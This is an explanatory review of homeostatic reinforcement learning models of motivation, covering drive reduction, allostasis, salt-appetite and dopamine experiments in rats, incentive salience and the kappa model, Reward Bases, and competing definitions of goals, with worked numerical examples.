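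An animal that learns by trial and error has to survive its errors. It can't learn from a fatal one, such as letting its body temperature rise above 45°C. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at a time. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. It moved at random at first, but a long run of steps in the wrong direction was unlikely, and each bad step made the agent less likely to repeat it. This works when harm builds up gradually, but it would not protect an animal from a mushroom that kills with one bite.

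### The shape of the drive

The theorem holds for any drive function, so evidence for this particular formula has to come from behaviour.

With a single bodily variable, the formula reduces to the deficit raised to the power n/m. If m = n, the drive equals the deficit, and one unit of food gives a reward of 1 whether the animal is starving or slightly hungry. If n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deficit. A unit of food that reduces the deficit from 10 to 9 then gives a reward of 100 − 81 = 19, while one that reduces it from 2 to 1 gives a reward of only 3. Rats behave more like this second case. When each food reward requires more lever presses than the last, hungrier rats press for longer before giving up. Keramati and Gutkin therefore want n to be greater than m. They also want m to be greater than 1, which makes one need reduce the value of meeting another.

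The same curve makes the animal averse to risk. With a deficit of 10, two units of food for certain are worth 100 − 64 = 36. An even chance of four units or nothing is worth 64 or 0, which averages 32, so the animal takes the certain meal.

Both papers have a problem with the constants m and n. The 2014 paper calls m = n = 1 the Euclidean (straight-line) case, but those values add the deficits (3 + 4 = 7), which is the "city-block" distance. The 2011 paper correctly gives m = n = 2 for the Euclidean case, but its condition that m > n > 2 would, with one variable, make food less rewarding to a hungrier animal.

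The formula also implies that eating past the set point reduces the total reward. With a squared drive and a deficit of 2, two units of food are worth 4. Four units overshoot the set point by 2 and are worth nothing, and five are worth −5. Several earlier models multiplied the strength of the need by the size of the reward, so in those models a larger portion is always better. Keramati and Gutkin proposed this difference as a test. They also predicted that an animal offered an improvement and a setback of equal size will choose the improvement first.

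### Taste as a forecast

Digestion takes time, yet dopamine neurons respond as soon as an animal tastes unexpected food. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the animal uses taste and smell to estimate what the food will do to its body. It calculates the reward from that estimate, but its internal state changes according to the food's actual effect. Milk that goes straight into the stomach has no taste, so the animal estimates no benefit and gets no reward. Saccharin causes the opposite error, because its sweet taste leads the animal to expect energy it doesn't provide.

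An experiment from 1969 separated the taste of water from its effect on the body. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which gave water by mouth to one group and through a stomach tube to the other. The first group soon switched to the yellow key, then slowed down as their thirst went away. The second group never switched. In related tests, the total amount of water determined when the animals stopped, whichever way it entered the body. The simulated agents also learned from the taste of the water and stopped because of its effect on the body.

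However, animals don't learn from taste alone. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 experiment in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better, regardless of taste. The model can account for this if the animal corrects its estimate afterwards, and later versions include such a correction.

People also eat when they are not hungry, especially if the food is rich in fat, sugar or salt. To model this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward for very palatable food:

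r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

With the squared drive, this is mathematically the same as raising the set point by T/(2K). If each portion supplies 2 units of energy (K) and the bonus (T) is 4, the animal behaves as though its set point were 1 unit higher. In the simulation, agents with ordinary food settled at the set point, and agents with palatable food of the same energy content settled above it. The modellers added the bonus by hand, so it describes overeating more than it explains it. They had some biological grounds for adding it, since drugs that stimulate opioid receptors in the brain's reward circuits make animals eat more fatty food. With the bonus, though, maximising reward no longer keeps the animal's body stable.

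### Are there really set points?

Some researchers doubt that the body has set points for variables such as weight. According to the "settling point" theory, body weight may be steady for the same sort of reason that a lake can stay at the same level for years. The lake's inflow happens to equal its outflow, and nothing in the lake represents the right level.

Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. A modeller can define a function that is lowest where the system settles, then treat that function as the drive and its lowest point as the set point. The mathematics works, but the set point becomes somewhat less useful as a psychological explanation. If a new stream raises the level of the lake, someone who called the old level a set point can only say that the set point has moved. The overeating model has the same problem, because the level at which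 the animal settles depends on the food available. A fixed set point is a much better approximation for body temperature, which stays nearly the same in very different surroundings, than for weight.

The model also assumes that the animal knows its internal state exactly. Keramati and Gutkin thought that relaxing this assumption might help explain disorders such as anorexia. *Homeostasis after injury* relaxes the assumption by modelling an agent that has to infer its internal state from noisy bodily signals.

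### Anticipation and allostasis

Hull's theory did not explain why an animal would increase its own drive, as rats do when they expect alcohol. An injection of ethanol lowers a rat's body temperature. In a 1980 experiment, rats received ethanol every day after a distinctive cue. The fall in temperature was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

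A simplified example shows why warming up beforehand helps. Suppose the ethanol will lower body temperature by 2 degrees, and the rat can raise it by 1 degree beforehand. With the squared drive, a rat that does nothing has a drive of 0 after the cue and 4 after the injection, while a rat that warms up has a drive of 1 both times. With γ = 0.9, the discounted drives add up to 3.6 for the first rat and 1.9 for the second, so warming up is better even though its immediate effect is a punishment. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents, which had a more realistic temperature curve, learned to make this choice from experience. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), agents that minimised only bodily error and the effort of moving also began to plan ahead when resources were sparse.

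Researchers who study allostasis, the regulation of the body by prediction, propose that the body responds to an expected demand by moving its set point. In this account, the cue would raise the rat's target temperature by a degree, and the rat would warm up to meet it. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the target stays fixed, and the rat accepts a small deviation now to avoid a large one later. Both accounts fit the temperature data.

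Textbooks usually explain fever as a rise in the body's temperature set point during an infection. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* instead treats it as a temporary departure from the set point, which the body tolerates because a high temperature helps return the immune system to normal and so reduces the total deviation over time.

The disagreement is partly about what "allostasis" means. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) counts both anticipation and adjustable set points as engineering versions of allostasis, and by that definition the 2014 model is already allostatic. Keramati and Gutkin proposed a test to distinguish their model from the rival theory. As they understand it, the rival theory allows only reflexes, such as shivering at a signal of cold, whereas in their model an animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth when it gets the signal. If an animal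 learned to do this, it would show that anticipation can be a learned choice, but it would not rule out a change in the animal's set point.

A fixed set point seems less adequate over weeks and months. Keramati and Gutkin suggested that set points that shift with experience could explain drug tolerance, and a later allostatic extension of their model reproduces the escalating cocaine intake seen in addiction.

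### Salt and dopamine

Rats normally avoid strong salt water but drink it eagerly when they are short of sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) used this appetite to test the model against brain activity as well as behaviour. The simulated agents had one bodily variable, sodium level, and chose between solutions of sodium, potassium and lithium salts. Lithium chloride tastes like sodium chloride to a rat but does not correct the sodium deficit.

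The researchers adjusted the model until its agents, like real rats, took only about a tenth of their fluid from the potassium solution when sodium was also available. They then compared the agents' prediction errors with dopamine measurements from sodium-depleted rats. Sodium and lithium produced a response, but potassium did not. Over ten infusions of sodium, the response was smaller in the last five than in the first five, in both the rats and the agents.

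The match is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. Duriez and colleagues assumed from the start that sodium and lithium have the same estimated value, so the agents were bound to respond to both. The decline over ten infusions fits the theory, but an ordinary prediction error also shrinks as a reward becomes familiar. Although the model did not differ significantly from the data, five or six rats per comparison are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The better evidence is that salt evokes no dopamine response in rats that have enough sodium, which a model with a fixed reward for salt would not predict.

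The theory also makes odd predictions that nobody had tested when the paper appeared. Rats that can choose between sodium and lithium should learn only about half the true value of the salty taste, because every drink of lithium teaches them that the taste brings no benefit. They should therefore drink more before they have had enough. Rats given only lithium should soon stop drinking it. Lithium also makes rats ill, so an experimenter would have to show that they stopped because it didn't meet their need for sodium.

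*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (the 2025 review) finds ample evidence that signals about the body's condition reach the dopamine system, and that the resulting responses change with the animal's needs, consistent with the model. How the brain encodes the drive itself remains unclear. Duriez and colleagues point out that neural activity that tracks a bodily variable could represent either the variable or the drive that the model calculates from it. It is also unclear how a rat can change its response to a salt cue immediately, before it has tasted salt in its new condition.

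### Simulated animals with bodies

Defining reward by bodily need does not reduce the number of states an agent has to learn about, so later researchers have used neural networks to handle them. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues simulated a four-legged animal with eight motorised joints in a walled arena containing red and blue food. Its reward was the fall in squared distance between its levels of two nutrients and their set point, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting its body. It learned to walk and to find food without a separate reward for either, because otherwise it could not keep its nutrients in balance.

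The researchers then asked whether it would eat like a real animal over a long period. Biologists study this by giving an animal a single food with the wrong balance of nutrients, so that it must eat too much of one, too little of the other, or some of both. Suppose the animal needs 10 units of each nutrient and its only food contains twice as much blue as red. Biologists have described three ways of compromising, and the simulated animals reproduced each of them when the researchers gave them a different metabolism:

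| Rule | Red and blue eaten | Metabolism in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance: stop as near the target as possible | 6 and 12 | Both nutrients matter and run down separately |
| Equal distance: make the shortage of one equal the excess of the other | 6.7 and 13.3 | A surplus of one nutrient makes up for a shortage of the other |
| No interaction: meet the target for one and ignore the other | 5 and 10 | Only blue matters |

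All three used the same learning method and reward, so differences in metabolism are enough to produce different eating habits, without a separate rule of choice for each species. The result does not show that real species differ for this reason, because the researchers chose each metabolism with its rule in mind. The averages also include only the simulated animals that survived the test.

In training, blue food had contained only the blue nutrient, but in the test every ball had the same mixture of nutrients, whatever its colour. Simulated animals that were short of the blue nutrient took in far too much red, apparently because they kept collecting blue balls. They could not correct this mistake because they had stopped learning before the test. Real animals can learn which foods supply a missing nutrient, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest continued learning as the next step.

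### Acts that serve no bodily need

Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable. They leave the rewards of company and novelty for later work, and accept that a parent may sacrifice its own bodily stability, or its life, for its young.

The obvious way to extend the theory is to add variables. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* includes social variables alongside bodily ones such as temperature. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), some agents can sense a partner's bodily state as well as their own. If a partner's hunger raised an agent's own drive, feeding the partner would be rewarding under the ordinary formula. Juechems and Summerfield treat money similarly, with a person's financial target as the set point.

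Extensions of this kind can explain too much, because a theorist who can add a variable whenever one is needed can account for any behaviour, even stamp collecting. A new variable is more convincing if there is independent evidence that the brain regulates it. Some evidence of this kind exists for social contact. The 2025 review describes work on hypothalamic circuits that seem to keep social contact near a preferred level, and that signal to the dopamine system much as hunger does.

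Money fits the set-point model less well. The standard drive function is symmetrical, so exceeding the set point is as bad as falling short by the same amount, but a person who hopes to save £10,000 and saves £11,000 does not usually feel punished. A modeller could remove the penalty for overshooting, but people who reach one savings target often adopt a higher one, and the theory does not explain where the new target comes from. Curiosity and play raise the same difficulty because they have no obvious set point.

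## Wanting: how a change of bodily state revalues what was learned

The drive equation gives the worth of a drink once an animal has tasted it, but it doesn't explain why a cue for the drink, such as a sound or a smell, can become attractive as soon as the animal's bodily state changes. Psychologists call this pull incentive salience, or "wanting". *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) compares it to a magnet, because it draws attention to a reward or its cue and makes an animal approach. In this theory, the brain recomputes the pull at every encounter from what the animal has learned about the cue and the present state of its body and brain.

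### What wanting is not

Liking is the pleasure of a reward as it arrives. Researchers measure it in rats by filming their reactions to tastes. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws after something sweet, and gapes after something disgusting. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence, studied animals whose dopamine they had depleted, and concluded that dopamine probably contributes to wanting but not to liking. Their later article, *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, traces wanting to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile ones that do not depend on it.

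Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, also describes evidence from people. Cocaine addicts worked for infusions too weak to feel, and chose them over infusions without the drug. In another experiment, thirsty volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it, while angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither group reported any change in mood. These experiments show only that wanting can occur without conscious pleasure. Berridge thinks that liking can be unconscious too, so the dopamine studies are better evidence that wanting and liking are distinct.

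According to Zhang and colleagues, wanting matches a cue's learned value only while the animal's condition is similar to what it was during learning.

A deliberate wish rests on a judgement about what would be good to have. Wanting usually matches the wish and makes it more urgent. In addiction the two can conflict. Some addicts know that a drug will give them little pleasure and isn't worth taking, and they wish to abstain, but a cue still triggers a strong urge for it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the urge to lasting changes that repeated drug use causes in the dopamine system. This evidence is harder to interpret than the animal experiments, because the cue might also temporarily change the person's judgement.

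### The salt experiments

Sodium is useful for separating wanting from learned value. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so when an experimenter first makes them short of sodium, they have had no chance to learn what salt is worth in that state.

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) fitted each of 12 rats with a tube that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. When a metal lever came out of one wall with a distinctive sound, the rat received a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, preceded a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever preceded nothing. Pressing a lever had no effect on what the rat received. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves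 against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with a hormone and a diuretic that together imitate the brain signals of sodium shortage. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it within seconds, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. None had tasted salt since the injections. The rats treated the sugar lever as before and went on ignoring the third one.

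The researchers then gave the rats the salt solution again. Signs of liking were 40 times as frequent as on any previous day, but the lever became no more attractive than before the tasting. Several days later, when the rats' sodium levels had recovered, the lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted the 9% solution in the meantime.

The rats had already learned to approach one metal lever for sugar, which may have made it easier for another lever to become attractive. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they did not approach the third lever. More importantly, over 80% of the rats also showed signs of liking towards the salt lever while it was out, so the experiment separates wanting from learned value but not from liking.

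Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier version with tones instead of levers. The researchers recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a deep brain structure that carries much of the reward circuit's output. At first these neurons fired strongly only to the tone for sugar. Once the rats were short of sodium, the neurons fired at least as strongly to the tone for salt, again before the rats had tasted any in that state. Rats can't approach or nibble a tone, so the change in firing was not a by-product of approaching the cue.

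### Why a stored value predicts avoidance

Suppose that training has given the salt lever a stored value of −1.3. The injections change the rat's body but not this number, so a model-free agent would still avoid the lever the next time it appeared.

The test itself would not teach the agent to approach the lever either. The lever now comes without salt, which is better than expected, so the prediction error is 0 − (−1.3) = 1.3. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored value rises to −0.65, then to −0.33, and continues toward 0 without becoming positive, so the agent would at most learn to ignore the lever.

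Adding sodium level to the state does not help an agent that stores its values in a table, because a rat that has never been short of sodium has no experience to fill in the entry for "salt lever, short of sodium". Homeostatic models that learn a single overall value have the same problem, as Millidge and colleagues point out. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, salt becomes rewarding as soon as a rat that is short of sodium tastes it, but the lever keeps the value it acquired from earlier tastings.

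### The kappa model

Zhang and colleagues add a factor κ (kappa) to the standard value equation, to represent the current state of the body and brain. The pull W of a cue is:

W = f(r, κ) + γV(next)

Here r is the reward that the animal has learned to associate with the cue, and V(next) is the learned value of whatever follows. The function f takes one of two forms:

- Multiplication: f = κr
- Addition: f = r + log κ

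If κ = 1, both forms leave the learned reward unchanged. A need or a drug can raise κ above 1, and satiation can lower it towards 0.

Multiplying a cue's value by κ can make an attractive cue more or less attractive, but it cannot make a repulsive cue attractive, because κ is always positive. With κ = 5, the salt lever's value would go from −1.3 to −6.5, and the salt-depleted rat would avoid it even more. Adding log κ instead can change the sign. If log κ = 2, the value becomes −1.3 + 2 = 0.7, and the rat approaches the lever.

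For log κ to be 2, κ must be about 7.4. The largest κ in Zhang and colleagues' illustration is 5, which raises the salt lever's value only to 0.3. Making the salt lever as attractive as a sugar lever with a value of 1.3 would require a κ of about 13.5. The model doesn't determine in advance which κ is right, so it can describe the reversal but could not have predicted its size.

Zhang and colleagues could have reversed the sign of a reward's value by multiplying it by a negative κ, but that would also reverse the order of similar rewards. If three salt solutions had values of −0.5, −1 and −1.5, multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the best. Adding 2 gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which preserves the order. They consider addition more realistic because the best of a group of rewards often stays the best when the whole group gains or loses value. Addition is less obviously right for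 sodium, because a stronger solution gives a depleted animal more of what it lacks.

An experiment with amphetamine, which increases dopamine activity, supports the multiplicative form. Rats learned that an early cue was followed by a late cue and then by sugar. Some had received repeated large doses of amphetamine a month before the test, which makes the dopamine system more reactive, and the researchers tested the rats with and without a fresh dose. If the sugar is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, the early cue normally has a value of 0.9 and the late cue a value of 1. Doubling κ raises the late cue to 2 but leaves the early cue at 0.9, because no reward immediately follows it. As the model predicts, the fresh and earlier doses mainly strengthened the ventral pallidum's response to the late cue.

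The model has more trouble explaining how κ finds the right cue. If log κ = 2 were added to the value of every lever, the results would be wrong for two of the three:

| Lever | Learned value | Value after adding 2 | What the depleted rats did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | −1.3 | 0.7 | Approached it for the first time |
| Sugar | 1.3 | 3.3 | Approached it as before |
| Third lever | 0 | 2 | Ignored it as before |

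Zhang and colleagues address this by giving each appetite its own κ, which acts only on its own rewards and their cues. But a stored value of −1.3 does not record whether the lever led to salt or to an electric shock, so some other part of the brain has to identify the lever as a cue for salt. The model also does not specify how a shortage of sodium sets κ. Berridge later accepted both points. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) concludes that the kappa model describes the change in value without explaining how the brain produces it.

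### Predicting the taste of salt

Dayan and Berridge propose that the cue leads the rat to predict a particular sensation, the taste of strong salt, and that the brain then evaluates this taste according to the body's current needs. This model-based prediction explains why the rat's response to the other levers did not change, since neither predicts salt.

A planner often estimates how good an outcome will be by remembering how good it was before. But these rats had only bad memories of strong salt, so they had to give the remembered taste a value it had never had.

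The prediction could nevertheless be simple. Ivan Pavlov suggested that a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory areas of the brain as the outcome it predicts. Pigeons, for example, peck a lit key differently depending on whether it predicts food or water. But the animal does not mistake the cue for the outcome. A hungry rat that has learned that another rat's arrival predicts food will approach and groom the other rat without trying to eat it.

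The cortex does not seem to be necessary for this revaluation, because rats without a neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, can still revalue what they have learned about salt when they run short of sodium. Dayan and Berridge mention that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex increased greatly in the 2013 experiment, but the increase was not statistically significant in the original data (p = 0.11).

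Rats often seem less flexible when they have to work for salt. In several older experiments, newly depleted rats did not favour an action that had earned salt until they had tasted salt in their new condition. One explanation is that choosing an action relies on remembered experience of the outcome, while being drawn to a cue does not. Another is that the rat can work out the new value but is unsure of it, so it relies on habit until tasting the salt resolves the uncertainty. Dayan and Berridge do not decide between these explanations, and they acknowledge that their proposal is not yet a complete algorithm.

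### A separate map for salt

Millidge and colleagues show that an agent can revalue the lever immediately without predicting a taste. Their model, Reward Bases, weights its value maps by the agent's needs. The salt map records how much salt to expect after each cue, not how good the salt will be.

If one squirt counts as 1 unit, the salt lever has a value of 1 in the salt map and the other two levers have 0. When the rat has plenty of sodium, salt has a weight of −1.3, so the salt lever is worth −1.3. If depletion changes the weight to 0.7, the lever is immediately worth 0.7. The other two levers keep their values, because any weight multiplied by 0 is 0. The change in weight is therefore enough to select the right cue, without a separate rule. In Millidge and colleagues' simulation, the model reproduced the rats' reversal, while a standard agent went on avoiding the salt lever.

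They also suggest that the weight could be proportional to the set point minus the current sodium level. It would then be negative when the body has too much sodium and positive when it has too little, and a rat could compute it without ever having experienced a shortage.

The drawback is that the rat must already have a salt map when salt is of no use to it. Millidge and colleagues assume that evolution provided one. That is reasonable for sodium, which every animal needs, but the model can revalue only the types of reward for which it has maps. A more general method, the successor representation, stores how often each place leads to every other place and can then work with any reward, but it needs much more memory. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three types of reward, it stored 1,296 numbers, while Reward Bases stored 108.

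Reward Bases also predicts that individual dopamine neurons respond more to some types of reward than to others. Millidge and colleagues tested this with existing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from a monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. The responses of seven neurons depended on the type of reward as well as its value. If all 19 had carried the same signal, those that responded most to the largest juice reward should also have responded most to the largest banana reward, but there was no such correlation. Most neurons responded to a mixture of the two types. Millidge and colleagues call the result preliminary because it comes from one animal.

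### Learning benefits and costs separately

Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, propose how the basal ganglia could combine a need with what an animal has learned. If m is the body's shortage of a resource and r is the amount that an action provides, the usefulness of the action is:

U = mr − r²/2

An action that provides r units when the shortage is m has a usefulness of mr − r²/2, which is half the amount by which it reduces the squared drive. The benefit, mr, grows with the shortage, but the subtracted term, r²/2, does not depend on it. An action that provides 2 units therefore has a usefulness of −2 when there is no shortage, 0 when the shortage is 1, and 2 when the shortage is 2.

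The basal ganglia contain "Go" neurons, which promote actions, and "NoGo" neurons, which suppress them. In the model, the Go neurons learn G = r and the NoGo neurons learn N = r²/2. Dopamine strengthens the Go neurons' effect and weakens the NoGo neurons' effect, so the output is DG − (1 − D)N, where D is the dopamine level. If D = m/(1 + m), the output always has the same sign as U. For the action that provides 2 units, G and N are both 2, so the output is −2 with no shortage, 0 with a shortage of 1, and about 0.67 with a shortage of 2.

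An animal that has learned both G and N can revalue an action immediately. In van Swieten and Bogacz's simulations, the model's main learning rule learned both quantities correctly when the level of motivation varied from trial to trial. The salt experiment is still a problem, because the rule changes G in proportion to the current shortage. A rat that has plenty of sodium throughout training has m = 0, so it learns the cost of salt but nothing about its benefit. Under this rule, it should keep avoiding the lever when it is depleted for the first time.

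A simpler version of the model, in which the need multiplies the prediction error, does better on a different experiment. Cone and colleagues measured dopamine responses in rats that had learned about a cue for salt either with enough sodium or while short of it, and tested them in both conditions. Dopamine responded mainly to the cue only in rats that were short of sodium during both training and testing. In rats trained with enough sodium and tested while short of it, dopamine responded to the salt instead, as though the rats had never learned the association. The simpler model reproduced this pattern, whereas standard RL predicts the same responses in every condition.

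These recordings appear to conflict with Robinson and Berridge's experiment, in which rats trained with enough sodium responded to the cue at once. Perhaps a rat with enough sodium learns about a cue for salt only if the salt is strong enough to disgust it, as the 9% solution was. One version of Reward Bases could account for this, because its learning rate depends on the square of the weight. A strong aversion speeds up learning as much as a strong need does, and a weight near 0 almost stops it.

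### Motivation as an input to a network

In *Neural Networks With Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021) give a neural network the agent's current needs as inputs and let it learn how they affect value. Their simulated agent moved around four rooms that offered water, food, sleep and play. Each need grew by 1 per step up to a ceiling, and fell to 0 when the agent entered the right room. When the ceiling was high, the best plan was to circle through all four rooms, spending three steps in each. This earned rewards of 9, 0 and 1 in each room, an average of 3.33 per step, compared with 1 for moving back and forth between two rooms.

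Networks that received the needs as inputs learned the circuit. Of 41 networks without these inputs, only one did, although the circuit was the best plan in most of their tests. Another network, trained with ceilings from 1 to 10, adapted to a ceiling of 15 without further training. It added a pause to the circuit and raised its average to 3.36.

That network had to extrapolate from familiar needs to stronger ones, whereas the salt experiment requires the sodium input to change sign, from −1 to +1. A network trained only with −1 might generalise correctly to +1, but the method does not guarantee this.

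Shuvaev and colleagues also compared a network with recordings of 149 neurons in the ventral pallidum of three mice. In some blocks of trials, sounds predicted different amounts of water, and in others they predicted puffs of air, which mice dislike. Both kinds of block included the same sound predicting that nothing would happen. The neurons' baseline firing on these identical trials depended on the kind of block, so it reflected more than the expected outcome. Of the 149 neurons, 55 fired more when the mice expected water and less when they expected air, 19 did the opposite, and 75 responded to both in the same direction.

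A network trained on the same task, with an extra input of +1 in water blocks and −1 in air blocks, developed two similar groups of opposed units. The resemblance suggests that the ventral pallidum could combine motivation with expected reward in the same way. Because the mice had experienced both kinds of block, the comparison does not show how an animal copes with a need it has never had.

### Experiments that could separate the models

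Reward Bases and the kappa model make different predictions about cues that come in sequence. If amphetamine acts like a stronger need, doubling the weight of a sugar map in Reward Bases would double the value of both cues in the amphetamine experiment, from 0.9 to 1.8 and from 1 to 2. The recordings fit the kappa model better, because mainly the response to the late cue changed. Dayan and Berridge describe a similar pattern when a food is made less valuable: a cue that directly predicts the food loses its effect immediately, but a cue learned about only through that direct cue is less affected. Repeating the salt experiment with two cues in sequence would test whether this also happens with a new need.

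A different experiment could distinguish Reward Bases from the prediction of a specific taste. Rats would learn that one cue predicts almond-flavoured salt solution and another predicts the same amount of banana-flavoured salt solution. Then, without presenting either cue, the experimenter would give them an almond-flavoured drink, make them ill, and deplete them of sodium. A rat that predicts the specific taste should prefer the banana cue. In Reward Bases, a single salt map would give both cues the same value. Adding a map for illness would not change this, because neither cue has ever been followed by illness.

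The role of dopamine also needs a more direct test. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the response of dopamine neurons to salt depends on the animal's sodium balance. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the basal ganglia that receives much of the brain's dopamine, did not change the animals' appetite for salt. The drug did have an effect, since it changed how much water they drank. According to *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, other researchers reduced sodium intake by inactivating the pathway to the nucleus accumbens from the region containing the dopamine neurons, but stimulating the dopamine neurons also reduced it. An appetite for salt may not depend on dopamine in the same way as the pull of a cue does. Blocking dopamine just before a newly sodium-depleted rat sees the salt lever would show whether the lever's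 pull depends on dopamine.

In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite change, as rats satisfied their need. They delivered salt solutions into the rats' mouths while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Only sodium-depleted rats showed appetitive behaviour, which faded during the session only if the solution was concentrated. In rats that became satiated, dopamine responses dropped sharply just before the behaviour changed, and only after the rats had received enough sodium to replace what depletion normally removes.

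The order of events is consistent with dopamine causing the change in behaviour, but does not prove it. The simplest versions of Reward Bases and of van Swieten and Bogacz's model do not explain why the drop is so sharp. In them, the response to salt is proportional to the remaining shortage, so it should decline a little with each infusion. Either the brain receives an abrupt signal that the shortage is over, or the weight it gives to salt depends on a threshold.

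## Goals: what they are and where the brain holds them

A need or a cue can influence an animal's behaviour without giving it a goal. Hunger makes food attractive, but a hungry person may work for another hour before deciding to eat. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) describe hunger as a state that can lead someone to select the goal of eating. In their account, the person has that goal only once they decide to eat, and it then directs their behaviour towards a specific end that they can recognise on reaching it.

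Although researchers have not agreed on a definition of a goal, Migó and Treadway find general agreement about what goals do. A goal limits which outcomes matter, which situations and actions are relevant, and how far ahead to look.

### Five definitions and one footballer

A woman plays football on Thursday evenings for the exercise. Halfway through a game, she wants to score. She now seems to have two goals at once, and five definitions in use would describe them differently:

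| A goal is… | Playing for exercise | Wanting to score |
|---|---|---|
| A reference level in a feedback loop | Sixty minutes of running, of which she has done thirty | One goal scored by her, against none so far |
| A represented outcome | Being fitter | The ball in the net |
| An option (a packaged policy with an end condition) | Chase the ball until the final whistle | Find space, take a pass and shoot, until she scores or loses the ball |
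| A chosen reward function | One point for each minute of running | One point for scoring |
| A task set (rules for what to notice and how to respond) | Look for chances to run | Look for gaps near the goal, and shoot instead of passing |

The feedback loop comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that covers thermostats. It suits the exercise, because the gap between thirty minutes and sixty shrinks steadily as she runs. It works less well for scoring, where the gap stays at one until the ball crosses the line and so can't guide her on the way. The distance from the ball to the net would change sooner, but a clever backward pass would increase it and so register as a step in the wrong direction.

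If a goal is a represented outcome, it can stay the same while the methods for reaching it change. A footballer whose shot is blocked can try to head in the next corner, still aiming to get the ball in the net. But she could also daydream about the same outcome on the bus. Molinaro and Collins therefore define a goal as a representation of a future state that someone is motivated to bring about. This definition excludes the daydream, but a modeller still has to explain what the motivation consists of.

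Unlike the mental picture, an option includes a way of acting and a point at which to stop. However, shooting and heading are different policies. If the player's goal is an option, either her goal changes whenever she changes her method, or the option has to contain every way of scoring, and these have only the outcome in common.

Reward functions give the most precise predictions of behavior. A player who earned a point for each minute of running would chase every loose ball, while one who earned a point for scoring would save her energy and wait near the net. But something else has to determine which reward function applies at a given moment. For example, a defender who is staying back today would still love to score, even though scoring is not her current goal.

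The idea of a task set fits evidence that goals change how the brain handles what a person sees and does. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment in which people imagined using objects to anchor a boat or start a fire. Activity in several areas of the cortex reflected how useful an object was for the current purpose, not just which object it was. In another experiment, activity in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, differed during the same grasping movement depending on whether the aim was to eat the object or put it somewhere. But someone can follow a task set without having the goal, as when a coach demonstrates a striker's movements without caring about scoring.

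The represented outcome is the most useful core for a definition because it persists when the method changes, but the definition must also link it to action. O'Reilly and colleagues make this link by defining a goal as a representation that combines an outcome the person cares about, the perceptions they use to judge progress, and a plan. They also use the feelings that accompany goals as an everyday test, though it is hard to apply to rats. If the footballer is disappointed at the final whistle not to have scored, scoring was one of her goals. Switching from one method to another usually causes no such disappointment.

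Migó and Treadway themselves define a goal more broadly, as a hidden, higher-level factor that determines which learning and decision processes a person applies. This definition could cover all five rows of the table, but someone must specify the reward, the policies and the stopping rule before it can predict whether the footballer will chase the ball or wait near the net.

None of this shows whether she wants to score for its own sake. O'Reilly uses scoring as an example of a plan-level goal that serves the outcome of winning, but this player doesn't mind who wins. O'Reilly and colleagues hold that every goal must ultimately rest on something evolution made rewarding, which can include impressing other people. She may want her teammates' admiration. An experimenter can test what an action is for by making the suspected outcome worthless and seeing whether the action continues.

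### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists call this method outcome devaluation, and the spoiled-food test of goal-directed behaviour is a simple version of it. A fuller experiment with a rat has four stages:

1. A hungry rat learns that the left lever delivers food pellets and the right lever delivers sugar water.
2. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes one of the foods unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of it or by making the rat ill afterwards.
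3. The rat returns to the levers, which now deliver nothing.
4. The experimenter offers both foods, to check that the rat really does avoid the devalued one.

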